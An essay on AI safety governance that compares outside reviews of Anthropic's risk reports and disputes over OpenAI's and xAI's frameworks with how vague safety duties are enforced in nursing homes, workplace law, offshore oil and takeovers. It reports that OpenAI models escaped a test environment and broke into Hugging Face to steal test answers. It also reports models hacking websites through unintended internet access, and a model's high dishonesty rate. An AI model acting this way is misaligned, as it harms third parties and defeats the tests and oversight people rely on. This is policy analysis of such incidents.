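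That last piece of evidence existed only because Anthropic had already released the model. The policy put the burden of proof on critics, so the weak survey did not hold up the release. If Anthropic had instead been required to make an adequate case first, METR's findings suggest that the survey would not have been enough. The company would have needed better evidence before release, and some of it, such as a survey with finer-grained answers, would have been easy to get.

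Reviewers' access and freedom varied a good deal over the year. METR (2026) received an unredacted text for an earlier review of a report on possible sabotage by Opus 4.6. In September, METR (2026) summarised its tests of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of the August Risk Report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November.

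| Review in 2026 | What the reviewers saw | What Anthropic controlled |
|---|---|---|
| February report, automated research | The report, internal material on the evidence, answers to questions | Redactions and a veto on publication; it used neither |
| Mythos 5.1, before release | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, ten working days of testing | It could edit the summary; METR approved the final text |
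| August report, misalignment | The internal Risk Report only | Redactions and a veto; it used neither |
| August report, automated research | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Redactions, whose existence METR could disclose |

METR, which had the fullest access, agreed that the models covered by the August report posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR was therefore questioning the conclusion that appears to determine whether outside review is compulsory. Five days later, Anthropic's securities filing treated the company's automated-research threshold as met.

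The public could see much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) stated METR's main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. So METR could check Anthropic's judgement, but everyone else mostly had to rely on METR's account.

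The reviews also came late. Anthropic published the second report, which covered the period to 15 July, on 14 August. METR's review of automated research appeared on 5 November, almost four months after the period ended and after Mythos 5.1 had arrived. A review that late can correct the record and improve the next report, but it can't inform the original decision.

### Templates and proposals for audits

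METR's template goes further than Anthropic's policy in the search for unlisted risks. METR based it mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, so it gives developers the same duty to look beyond the four named risks. The search draws on incident reports, monitoring of released models and information from public bodies. In the August 2025 version, the developer publishes which risks it considered and its reasons for including or excluding each one. If OpenAI did this for its list of exactly four categories, outsiders could see which other risks it had considered and why it had dropped them.

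By default, the template also lets the developer go ahead only when it deems the risk acceptable, and the developer reassesses whenever the assumptions behind that decision change. In the November version, outside evaluators can test the most capable models on sale, see the models' reasoning and use versions with few safeguards. But the imaginary developer still judges what is acceptable. METR does not present the template as its recommendation and does not believe it would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

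Developers and evaluators have also proposed regular outside audits. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than in its earlier work. METR wants the whole industry to adopt periodic assessments of the risks from companies' internal use of AI. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the developers that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In that October announcement, Anthropic named METR as one of its embedded evaluators and said it was also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

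These arrangements leave open what happens when an auditor disagrees with the company. A pledge to work with auditors doesn't oblige a company to follow their advice. Amodei's proposed legislation would make testing and auditing compulsory. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go further by having third parties determine whether a developer's safety argument is adequate. Under its own policy, Anthropic determines that itself, and it says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

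### From principles to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin by requiring developers to follow high-level principles, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure. Regulators and third parties would closely monitor how developers complied, while governments urgently built up their own expertise. The requirements would probably become more specific as knowledge improved, though some could be rules from the start and others might stay general for longer.

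The proposal rests on seven stated assumptions:

- the risks are poorly understood and change quickly;
- many safety practices are still immature;
- developers are best placed to invent better ones;
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest;
- regulators lack expertise and information;
- regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules;
- developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

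Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if these assumptions are wrong, but evidence from 2026 supports several of them. Even with extensive access, METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret what they saw. METR's review of the survey also fits the idea that judging is easier than writing rules. Nobody would have thought to write a rule about the answer options in a staff survey, but a competent reviewer spotted the problem. However, METR is a specialist group, and a new government office might not have noticed it.

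The fifth assumption causes the most trouble for the plan, because a regulator that lacks expertise and information can't oversee anyone closely. If governments adopt the principles but never build the expertise, developers will interpret the principles for themselves, as they already do with catch-all clauses.

Anthropic has so far moved the other way, from specific rules to looser ones, and now considers a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid". If Schuett and colleagues are right, Anthropic may have written detailed technical rules before anyone knew enough to write good ones. The company says it hopes its recommendations for the industry will become more specific over time.

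Procedural rules can be set sooner than technical tests. A biology test may be useless within a year, but a duty to date a finding and name its author still works when models improve. A government could therefore set most of the procedural steps now and leave "unacceptable" as a principle until evaluators know more.

### When every step is complete and the judgement is bad

The main objection is that a developer can follow the whole procedure and still reach a bad judgement. It can search on schedule, name an officer, hold the release until a finding is written, and then release something dangerous. Having a complete file may even make it more confident.

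In one worrying example, Anthropic's contractors exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months while its filters against biological weapons were off, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in August and downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. METR's review of the February report couldn't have caught the problem because METR had not examined the sections on biological weapons. Reviewers can check a company's reasoning about the facts it gives them, but they may be unable to tell when a fact is missing.

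Mowshowitz describes another failure to notice. In one set of tests, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents a model hacked real websites. The company found this only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. He was still impressed that Anthropic disclosed so many of its mistakes. A regular duty to report deviations probably contributed to that disclosure, although it did not prevent the mistakes.

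Substantive review, in which the reviewer examines whether the judgement was sound, deals with part of the objection. It works best for catching bad inferences. METR didn't have to define acceptable risk to see that a survey answer that could mean anything from 0 to 50 per cent couldn't show that a risk was very low. A reviewer who checked only the procedure would have recorded that Anthropic had carried out the survey and published a report.

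It also requires access to more than the company's own account. Jurkovic and colleagues described their October review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. A reviewer with only the report can find contradictions in it but can't discover that a filter was off. An embedded evaluator with access similar to an employee's has a better chance of discovering this, if they can choose what to look at.

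Independence is harder to arrange. METR did the Mythos 5.1 evaluation without payment, which removes one conflict of interest, but it needs Anthropic's cooperation to do such work. Anthropic never used its veto over two of the reviews, but the veto is still a weakness, because a reviewer who knows the company can suppress a report may soften it. METR said in the spring that it wanted to limit such control to redactions, and its November review had moved in that direction. A law that gave auditors a right of access would make them less dependent on a developer's goodwill than any of these agreements does.

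Agreed criteria are the rarest of the three. In August, Anthropic argued at length in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models posed little risk from misalignment. It claimed that its "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning roughly that it had considered the right ways for things to go wrong. Mowshowitz rejected this claim. The company had listed eight pathways to disaster and explained how it had dealt with each, but he thought this was weak evidence about a ninth that nobody had thought of. Neither side can point to an accepted test that would settle the dispute. Anthropic allowed for some of this uncertainty by rating the risk "low", although its argument, taken at face value, supported "very low".

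When reviewers lack agreed criteria, a company can fairly treat their objections as one more opinion. A drafter could still require the company to publish a reply to each serious objection before release. The company would keep the final decision, and an auditor could check the dates to see whether it replied before releasing.

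## How general duties are judged and enforced in other fields

The reviewers of Anthropic's reports had no accepted test for whether a judgement about risk was sound. Inspectors and judges in other fields have spent decades applying duties about as vague as "act on unacceptable risk". Their record gives some evidence on whether outsiders can apply such a duty consistently and what they need to do so.

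### Thirty-one standards against five hundred

In 1987, after a series of scandals, Australia adopted 31 broad standards for nursing homes. One called for a "homelike environment", and another required staff to respect residents' dignity. By 1986, American inspectors had more than 500 federal standards to check, and state rules brought the total to over a thousand for most of them. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, compared the two systems. They had expected the Australian standards to be unreliable, with two inspectors often rating the same home differently, and they admit that the standards had embarrassed them in front of American officials.

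To measure reliability, the researchers sent a senior nurse into about 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria alongside the government's inspection team. The nurse and the team could not discuss the standards during the visit, and each then rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". The reliability coefficient for a home's total score (1 would be perfect consistency) was 0.93 before they compared notes and 0.96 afterwards. Even on the standard for a homelike environment, they gave the same rating in 88 per cent of homes. The average home in the study met only 18 of the 31 standards, so they weren't agreeing simply because everything passed.

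American studies found much less agreement. In Wisconsin, state and federal teams cited 437 deficiencies in 20 homes and agreed on 8 per cent of them. In Tennessee, a second team repeated only 25 per cent of the first team's citations. The highest agreement, from a study of three states, was 58 per cent.

These figures aren't directly comparable because the American percentages count only the faults that inspectors cited, whereas the Australian ones also count agreement that a standard was met. If two inspectors each cite 10 of 100 standards and have five in common, they agree on 90 per cent of the standards but on only a third of the faults that either cited. A rough conversion still suggests that the gap is real. If 88 per cent agreement was typical and each side found 13 of the 31 standards unmet, they would have agreed on about 75 per cent of the faults that either side found.

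Braithwaite and Braithwaite attribute the result to how inspectors used the standards. An Australian team could discuss all 31 standards, list the good and bad evidence on each, and justify its ratings to the home's managers. If the home appealed, a review panel saw the worksheets. American teams could not discuss a thousand rules, so they formed a general impression of what was wrong, searched for a rule to cite, and ticked "met" for the rest without reading them. The long list therefore gave inspectors more discretion, because they could choose which rules to use.

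Managers also learned from detailed instructions what to prepare for. When inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, some homes wheeled in residents who were asleep. Australian inspectors asked residents what they thought, so two inspectors could both discover what a vague word like "privacy" meant. Managers understood the standards much as the inspectors did. When 410 directors of nursing rated their own homes soon after an inspection, they agreed with the inspectors on 92 per cent of ratings on average. Almost all directors of nursing in Australia had taken a course on the standards.

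The study has serious limits. All the samples were small, and the Australian test compared inspectors only within a state, although the researchers believed from their fieldwork that inspectors in different states applied the standards differently. They also concede that Australian inspectors may have agreed because they only did "shallow digging". American inspectors who watched staff hand out medicines often found error rates of 10 per cent or more, a problem that the Australian visits consistently missed.

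Later events in Australia support that last concern, showing that outsiders can apply a broad standard consistently and still all be wrong. The country moved to an accreditation system with 44 expected outcomes, most of them still broad. In 2016, the Oakden home in South Australia passed all 44. The following year, the state's chief psychiatrist reported abuse and neglect there, and the government closed it. *Regulating Aged Care*, a later book from the same research group, is largely about ritualism, in which people carry out inspections but lose sight of their purpose.

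### America's General Duty Clause

Congress put a catch-all clause into American workplace law in 1970. The General Duty Clause requires every employer to provide a workplace "free from recognized hazards" that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) uses it where no specific standard applies. Courts have made this broad sentence easier to judge by requiring OSHA to prove four things in each case:

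- an activity or condition at the workplace presented a hazard to an employee;
- the employer or its industry recognised the hazard;
- the hazard caused, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm;
- a feasible measure would have eliminated the hazard or materially reduced it.

OSHA must also show that a reasonably prudent employer who knew the industry would have taken that measure.

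The best-known case began in February 2010, when a killer whale called Tilikum pulled a trainer into a pool during a show at SeaWorld in Orlando and killed her. OSHA had no standard on killer whales, so it cited the company under the General Duty Clause. SeaWorld argued that its training programme controlled the danger and that it lacked fair notice of what the clause required. The D.C. Circuit ruled against SeaWorld by two votes to one in *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014).

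Much of the proof came from SeaWorld's own precautions and incident reports. The company had already banned trainers from swimming with Tilikum, who had killed a trainer in 1991, and it kept guests several feet away from him. Its reports described whales biting trainers and pulling them into the water, sometimes without any of the warning signs that trainers had learned to look for. It was also easy to prove that better protection was feasible, because after the death at issue SeaWorld had started keeping trainers behind a barrier or at a distance from Tilikum. The judges could therefore ask whether the company knew of the danger and whether it could have done what it later did, rather than decide in the abstract how much danger is too much.

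A breach may be harder to prove this way against a company that keeps poor records, because detailed records of near misses give the regulator evidence. The fine was also only $7,000. OSHA had proposed $70,000 for a wilful violation, but the administrative judge found the violation serious rather than wilful.

Heat has been much harder for OSHA to police. After a 60-year-old roofer died of complications from heat stroke in 2012, OSHA issued a citation, but the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, the independent body that hears appeals against citations, threw it out. According to Safety+Health's *OSHA's General Duty Clause*, the commission found that the heat index had not reached even the "caution" level on the National Weather Service's chart, and that OSHA had not shown the work to be strenuous. The commission said the case showed how difficult heat was to address without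 a specific standard.

OSHA makes the same complaint about its General Duty Clause in *Heat Injury and Illness Prevention in Outdoor and Indoor Work Settings*, which proposes a specific standard for heat. The agency says that under the clause it can't require an employer to fix a hazard until it has proved in a legal proceeding that the hazard exists. It usually needs expert witnesses to do this, and it has to prove it again for each employer. Between April 2022 and June 2024, its heat programme carried out 5,038 inspections. These led to 736 warning letters but only 56 citations under the clause, or about one citation for every 90 inspections.

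There seems to be no good overall figure for how many general duty clause citations survive a challenge. Eric Conn, a lawyer who defends employers, told Safety+Health that challenges succeed more often against these citations than against those based on specific standards. Outcomes also depend heavily on the type of hazard. Mondaq's *Workplace Violence and Heat Stress* reports that the Review Commission has consistently upheld citations for workplace violence. However, one of its judges vacated a citation against a psychiatric hospital in Massachusetts. A likely reason violence citations fare better than heat citations is that a hospital knows when a patient has attacked a nurse, but nobody can say exactly when warm weather becomes a hazard.

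Enforcement has also varied with politics. OSHA issued 3,816 General Duty Clause citations in the 1979 financial year, under President Carter, and 533 in 1982, under President Reagan. In 2018, it issued about 900, or 1.5 per cent of all its citations. The wording of the clause was the same throughout. In a pair of decisions on heat and violence, two members of the Review Commission, which judges the citations, called the clause a "stopgap" that should not serve as a "catchall", according to Katten's *OSHRC Disapproves Use of General Duty Clause as Enforcement Tool*.

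In July 2025, OSHA proposed a narrower reading of the general duty clause. Under *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025), an employer would not have to remove a hazard that is integral to a professional or performance-based occupation if doing so would fundamentally alter the activity, but would still have to make reasonable efforts to control it. The proposal moves towards the dissent in the SeaWorld case by Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, who argued that Congress never meant such vague words to let officials remake sports and entertainment. OSHA also cites recent Supreme Court decisions that require clear authorization from Congress before an agency settles questions of great economic and political significance.

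The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for workers, opposed the change in a public comment. JD Supra's *OSHA’s Proposed General Duty Clause Modifications* argues that critics have exaggerated the change's reach, and OSHA estimates that it would affect only about 1,500 employees. The change was still a proposal in July 2026, but eleven years after winning the SeaWorld case, OSHA had decided that it had probably claimed too much power, even though Congress had not changed the clause in that time.

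### Britain's reversed burden

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 contains a similar duty but makes it much easier to enforce. Employers must ensure the health, safety and welfare of their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and they owe a similar duty to members of the public whom their work might endanger.

The phrase already had a legal meaning. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed by a collapsing tunnel wall, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. As a rough formula, that means

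*C* > *d* × *p* × *H*

*C* is the cost of the precaution, *p* is how much it lowers the chance of harm, *H* is the size of the harm, and *d* is a number above 1 that gives extra weight to safety. The courts have never fixed a value for *d*.

Under section 40 of the Act, once the prosecution has shown that the employer exposed people to a risk, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords held that prosecutors need not identify what the employer should have done differently. An American inspector, by contrast, must identify a feasible remedy and prove that it would have worked.

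Section 40 makes defendants prove their innocence, which is unusual in criminal law, and an employer challenged it on human rights grounds. The Court of Appeal upheld the section in *R v Davies* (2002), partly because employers are in the best position to know what they could have done.

British prosecutors don't have to wait for an injury. Inspectors found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in the cooling system of the Science Museum in London. The Court of Appeal held in 1993 that the prosecution did not have to prove that anybody had inhaled them, because a possibility of danger to the public was enough. But in *R v Porter* (2008), the same court quashed a headmaster's conviction over a child who had jumped from some steps at school, because the risk was no greater than those of everyday life.

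Section 17 of the Act also makes the broad duty more predictable. If an employer has not followed a relevant approved code of practice, the court treats the breach as proved unless the employer shows that it met the duty in some other way. Cautious employers therefore have a precise rule to follow, but they may still use a better method. This comes close to an arrangement John Braithwaite later defended in *Rules and Principles* (2002). He argued that binding principles backed by non-binding rules give more certainty than rules alone when the subject is complex, changing and worth a lot of money.

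Under section 22, an inspector who believes an activity involves a risk of serious injury can issue a notice prohibiting it. The notice can take effect immediately, and an appeal does not suspend it unless a tribunal agrees. The work therefore stays stopped while the employer argues its case, whereas under the American clause it normally continues while OSHA argues.

### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

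The worst accident in the history of offshore oil happened despite a general duty. On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that a colleague had removed one of its safety valves for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations in 1990. He proposed requiring every operator to present a safety case and moving responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

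Regulations made in 1992 carried this out. An operator must produce a safety case that identifies the hazards that could cause a major accident, evaluates the risks and shows how the operator will control them. It may not operate the installation until HSE has accepted the safety case. This means that somebody other than the operator has judged the argument before anyone is exposed to the danger, although HSE's acceptance doesn't guarantee that the platform is safe.

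Once HSE accepts the case, the operator must follow the procedures in it, and departing from them can be a crime. The broad duty leads to specific commitments that an inspector can check on the platform, such as how often staff test a certain valve. California's SB 53 also holds AI developers to documents they write themselves, but nobody has to accept those documents first. An offshore operator also needs HSE's acceptance before it makes a material change to its safety case, whereas a developer in California can explain a change afterwards.

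No accident on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened on a British platform since. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because such disasters were also rare before 1988, and the industry changed its equipment and training at the same time.

Safety cases can also become paperwork. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. In his official review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Its writers assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they set out to document that conclusion instead of testing it. The organisations that should have challenged them did not do so. An outside decision-maker therefore helps only if it has the expertise and the time to read the argument sceptically.

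### When a buyer can walk away

Company takeovers are a useful comparison because, like major model releases, they are rare, varied and worth billions. Months can pass between signing a takeover agreement and completing it, so most American agreements let the buyer withdraw if the target company suffers a "material adverse effect", which the contract typically defines as something like a serious deterioration in the business. The clause is a catch-all for bad news that the lawyers couldn't list in advance. It usually excludes general problems, such as a recession, unless they harm the target disproportionately.

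Buyers who invoke the clause nearly always lose. The leading court for such disputes, the Delaware Court of Chancery, set a strict standard in *IBP v. Tyson* (2001). Tyson had agreed to buy a meat company and then regretted it after a bad quarter. The court, applying New York law, held that the change must substantially threaten the target's overall earning power for a significant length of time. In *Hexion v. Huntsman* (2008), it added that this means years rather than months, and that the buyer bears a heavy burden of proof. Judges are wary because a buyer who has changed its mind has an incentive to exaggerate a setback.

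*Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018) was the first case in which a Delaware court found a material adverse effect that let a buyer withdraw from a deal. Fresenius, a German healthcare group, had agreed in April 2017 to pay about $4.3 billion for Akorn, an American generic drug maker. Akorn's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation fell by 55 per cent that year, after years of growth. The decline had lasted a full year, and its causes were specific to Akorn and showed no sign of going away.

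Anonymous letters also alleged serious problems with Akorn's laboratory data. The agreement gave Fresenius reasonable access to Akorn's staff and records, so it could send in lawyers and technical experts to investigate. They found failures so widespread that regulators could not rely on the company's data. The judge, Travis Laster, estimated that fixing the problems would cost about $900 million, or 21 per cent of Akorn's value, and found that this was a material adverse effect too. He declined to treat any percentage as a general threshold. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the result two months later.

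Fresenius won because it had audited accounts, a contractual right to inspect the company, and enough money at stake to justify paying for a long investigation and a trial. Laster's decision ran to 246 pages. Few members of the public could investigate and sue an AI developer in a similar way, even if a court would hear them.

Material adverse effect clauses, which let a buyer withdraw if the business it is buying is badly damaged, remain hard to use. In *AB Stable v. MAPS Hotels* (2020), a buyer tried to abandon a $5.8 billion purchase of luxury hotels after the pandemic had emptied them. The court held that the pandemic fell within one of the contract's exceptions, so the buyer could not rely on a material adverse effect. But the seller had also promised to keep running the business as it had in the past, and it had closed hotels and cut staff without asking for consent. The court let the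 buyer withdraw because the seller had broken that narrower promise. To decide this, the judge compared what the seller did with its past practice and did not have to measure how bad the damage was.

### What carries over to AI

In each of these fields, outsiders had something that gave the vague words a practical meaning. AI has only partial equivalents.

| Field | What outsiders relied on | Nearest equivalent in AI |
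|---|---|---|
| Australian nursing homes | Residents' views; inspectors and managers who shared an understanding of the standards | A few specialist reviewers, with no common training |
| General Duty Clause | Past accidents, company records, a remedy already in use | Incident reports, system cards, rivals' safeguards |
| British workplaces | Codes of practice; an employer that must justify itself | The EU's Code of Practice |
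| Offshore platforms | A safety case that a regulator accepts before operation | Risk Reports, which nobody has to accept |
| Company takeovers | Accounts, rights of access, a trial | Outside reviews, mostly by agreement with the developer |

Because there are only about a dozen developers, a regulator could know each one far better than OSHA knows millions of workplaces, and it could put permanent staff in each company. But with so few companies, cases would be rare, and a vague phrase would take longer to gain a settled meaning. It took 17 years from *IBP* for a Delaware court to find a clear example of a material adverse effect, and AI models would change a great deal in that time.

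A sparse accident record matters most for a duty like the American General Duty Clause, because OSHA has to show that the employer or the industry recognised the hazard. In the SeaWorld case, it could point to three earlier deaths. For an AI risk, there may be none. But developers publish a good deal about dangers they have noticed. If the clause applied to harm from AI models, OpenAI's announcement that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra would be strong evidence that it recognised the hazard. A duty limited to recognised hazards could also cover a known but unlisted risk such as persuasion, but not one that nobody has thought of. It would also give companies a reason to write less down, unless the law separately required them to keep records.

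Judging conduct after the event is a poor safeguard against the worst harms. The American cases mostly begin with a death, and *Akorn* depended on a year of bad results. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, a later finding that the developer had breached its duty would do little for the victims, and the developer might not have the money to compensate them. The British methods suit such harms better, because the Science Museum could be guilty without anyone being infected, an inspector can stop dangerous work at once, and an offshore operator needs acceptance before it starts work.

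Those methods work only if someone can estimate the risk. Suppose a safeguard would cost $50 million and might prevent a disaster that would do $100 billion in damage, and a court sets *d* at 3. Under the earlier formula, the developer must adopt the safeguard unless it lowers the chance of disaster by less than 1 in 6,000. If reasonable experts' estimates of that reduction range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, nobody can prove whether it is above or below 1 in 6,000, so whoever has the burden of proof loses. This happens only in borderline cases for an ordinary factory, but it might happen in most cases involving AI.

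A reversed burden of proof is powerful, perhaps too powerful. The court in *Davies* accepted it partly because an employer knows the relevant facts. An AI developer knows more than outsiders do about its tests and safeguards, but it may know little more than they do about how dangerous the model is. If the developer had to prove the model safe, the duty could in effect ban harmless models. British law avoids this because the test is whether the employer could reasonably have done more, a question a developer can answer even when it can't measure the remaining risk.

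In American law, a general duty is especially hard to enforce when the only way to comply is to stop the activity. In *Pelron* (1986), a chemical company faced a citation for the "possibility" that a dangerous gas might build up. The Review Commission rejected the citation because nobody could ever remove that possibility, and the D.C. Circuit later observed that the only remedy would have been to close the plant. SeaWorld lost partly because it could keep putting on shows with a barrier in place. Using a general duty to make an AI developer improve its monitoring would resemble the SeaWorld order, while using one to forbid training a model at all would be more like *Pelron*. Legislators who want regulators to be able to forbid training would probably have to grant that power explicitly, as the offshore regulations did.

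The lack of settled practice may be the easiest gap to narrow. A court could ask what a reasonably prudent developer would have done, but that test helps little if the whole industry is careless. American judges have recognized this since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which a tugboat company was held liable for not carrying working radios even though most of its competitors didn't carry them either. The SeaWorld judgment suggests a more demanding test, which compares a company's conduct with the precautions it has already shown it can take. A developer that once delayed a release to add stricter security would struggle to argue later that such a delay was impossible. Approved codes could add more detail, and a regulator could update them without amending the law.

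Reviewers could also measure how much they agree, as the Braithwaites did with inspectors. METR worked alone when it examined Anthropic's evidence on automated research in 2026, so we can't tell whether a second team with the same access would have reached the same conclusions. Two teams could rate the same safety argument separately and then compare their reasons, which would cost little compared with training a model. If they disagreed widely, a duty to keep risk "acceptable" would mean little more than the opinion of whichever reviewer the company got. Even if they agreed, someone would still have to investigate further to check that they hadn't all missed the same thing.

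## What happened when AI frameworks met cases their wording did not settle

When OSHA and an employer disagree about what the General Duty Clause requires, they can take the dispute to a commission and then to a court. AI developers and their critics have no similar body to turn to before a model's release, so a developer's reading of its own framework usually stands. Several such disagreements became public in 2025 and 2026, and they offer a rough test of two predictions. Supporters of specific triggers expect vague wording to let developers avoid their commitments, while supporters of a general duty expect precise wording to fit new cases badly. The cases partly support both predictions. They also suggest that the wording matters no more than what a developer does when it can't tell whether a model has met a trigger.

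### OpenAI's two columns

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the company's main duties in a table. For a model with "High" cyber capability, the level below Critical, the safeguards column includes protections "against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment, and the entry has no condition attached. These protections are meant to catch a model that deceives OpenAI's staff or works against them. In a neighbouring column on risks, OpenAI warns that a model able to bypass its controls could undermine OpenAI's other precautions "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

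GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026) called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and explained that the company had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy. It monitored its staff's use of the model, though not in real time, and conceded that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

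The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53, as Fortune's Beatrice Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026). Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the campaign group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, that its substitute tests had shown no long-range autonomy, and that its Safety Advisory Group agreed.

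The critics seem to have the better reading of the text. The framework has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, which already proposes a misalignment report for any model that combines such autonomy with a High capability in any tracked category. If the cyber entry implicitly included the same condition, it would add very little. OpenAI's reading isn't absurd, though, because a safeguard is presumably meant to address the risk described beside it. There was also some doubt before the dispute began. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, said that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger these safeguards.

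The evidence on autonomy was mixed too. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80 per cent of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, up from 53 per cent for its predecessor, and OpenAI thought the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". OpenAI could not rule out that the model could automate a whole cyber operation, a capability close to the company's own definition of long-range autonomy. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that Irregular, a security company, set it under realistic constraints.

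OpenAI resolved its doubts in opposite directions within the same document. It had no definitive evidence that the model had High capability in cybersecurity, but it applied the safeguards against misuse because it couldn't rule that out. It also had no robust test of long-range autonomy, and it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards against misalignment.

Outsiders could learn a good deal from public documents, including the wording, the High designation and the weakness of the monitoring, but they could not establish whether the model had long-range autonomy or whether OpenAI's internal use was "large-scale". The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

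### The Hugging Face breach and the duty to halt

The argument returned in July 2026, when OpenAI admitted that two models had escaped from a closed environment during a cybersecurity test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had just released, and the other was a stronger model that it had not yet released. They exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that the model behind the breach clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines*).

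Several experts also thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development". One way to reach that level requires working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened systems. Johnston thought a plain reading of the threshold covered the breach. But he accepted that "of all severity levels" left room for argument, since a model might also have to show it could take control of the core of an operating system. The other way to reach the level, a new strategy for attacking hardened targets, doesn't mention severity and sounds closer to what happened. Someone would still have to decide whether the strategy was new and whether Hugging Face counted as hardened.

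OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the threshold, but it promised a technical report after its review. On 7 August, OpenAI said it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. By then it had also imposed a two-week pause on some of its frontier training. That made it hard for critics to show that OpenAI had ignored a duty to halt, even if they were right that the duty applied.

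The duty to halt was no clearer when OpenAI itself raised the Critical level, for Astra. The framework requires a halt "until we have specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this allows OpenAI to resume as soon as it has written down what those safeguards are, though many readers would expect all work to stop until they were running. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter controls. It restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it confirmed that Astra met the threshold.

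Even with all these dates, an outsider couldn't prove a breach, because whether there was one depends on what "specified" means and on whether a model that might be Critical has already "reached" that level. The precautions were still burdensome. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models took roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored, and said that the new security standards had delayed research.

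### xAI's limit of one in two

In August 2025, xAI adopted a very plain criterion for deployment. It would deploy a system only if its dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", as quoted in the forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and then explicitly states the opposite.

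About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent. According to xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the result did not "currently pose serious concerns" because the model was for coding and xAI did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. But the quoted criterion makes no exception for coding models, and xAI ran the test because, as it acknowledged in the card, people could use the model for general chat.

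This is the clearest breach among the disputes. Because xAI had published both numbers, anyone could confirm it without access to the company's files or a view about acceptable risk. Brittney Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, adds in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it works as an agent.

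It is less clear whether the breach made anyone less safe. The forum post argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. xAI also ran the test outside the kind of coding software it had built the model for, and it suspected that its safety training had raised the score by teaching the model to answer all but clearly harmful requests. If these points are right, the limit was an example of what Diver called misspecification, because everyone could tell when a model had crossed it, but crossing it was weak evidence of danger.

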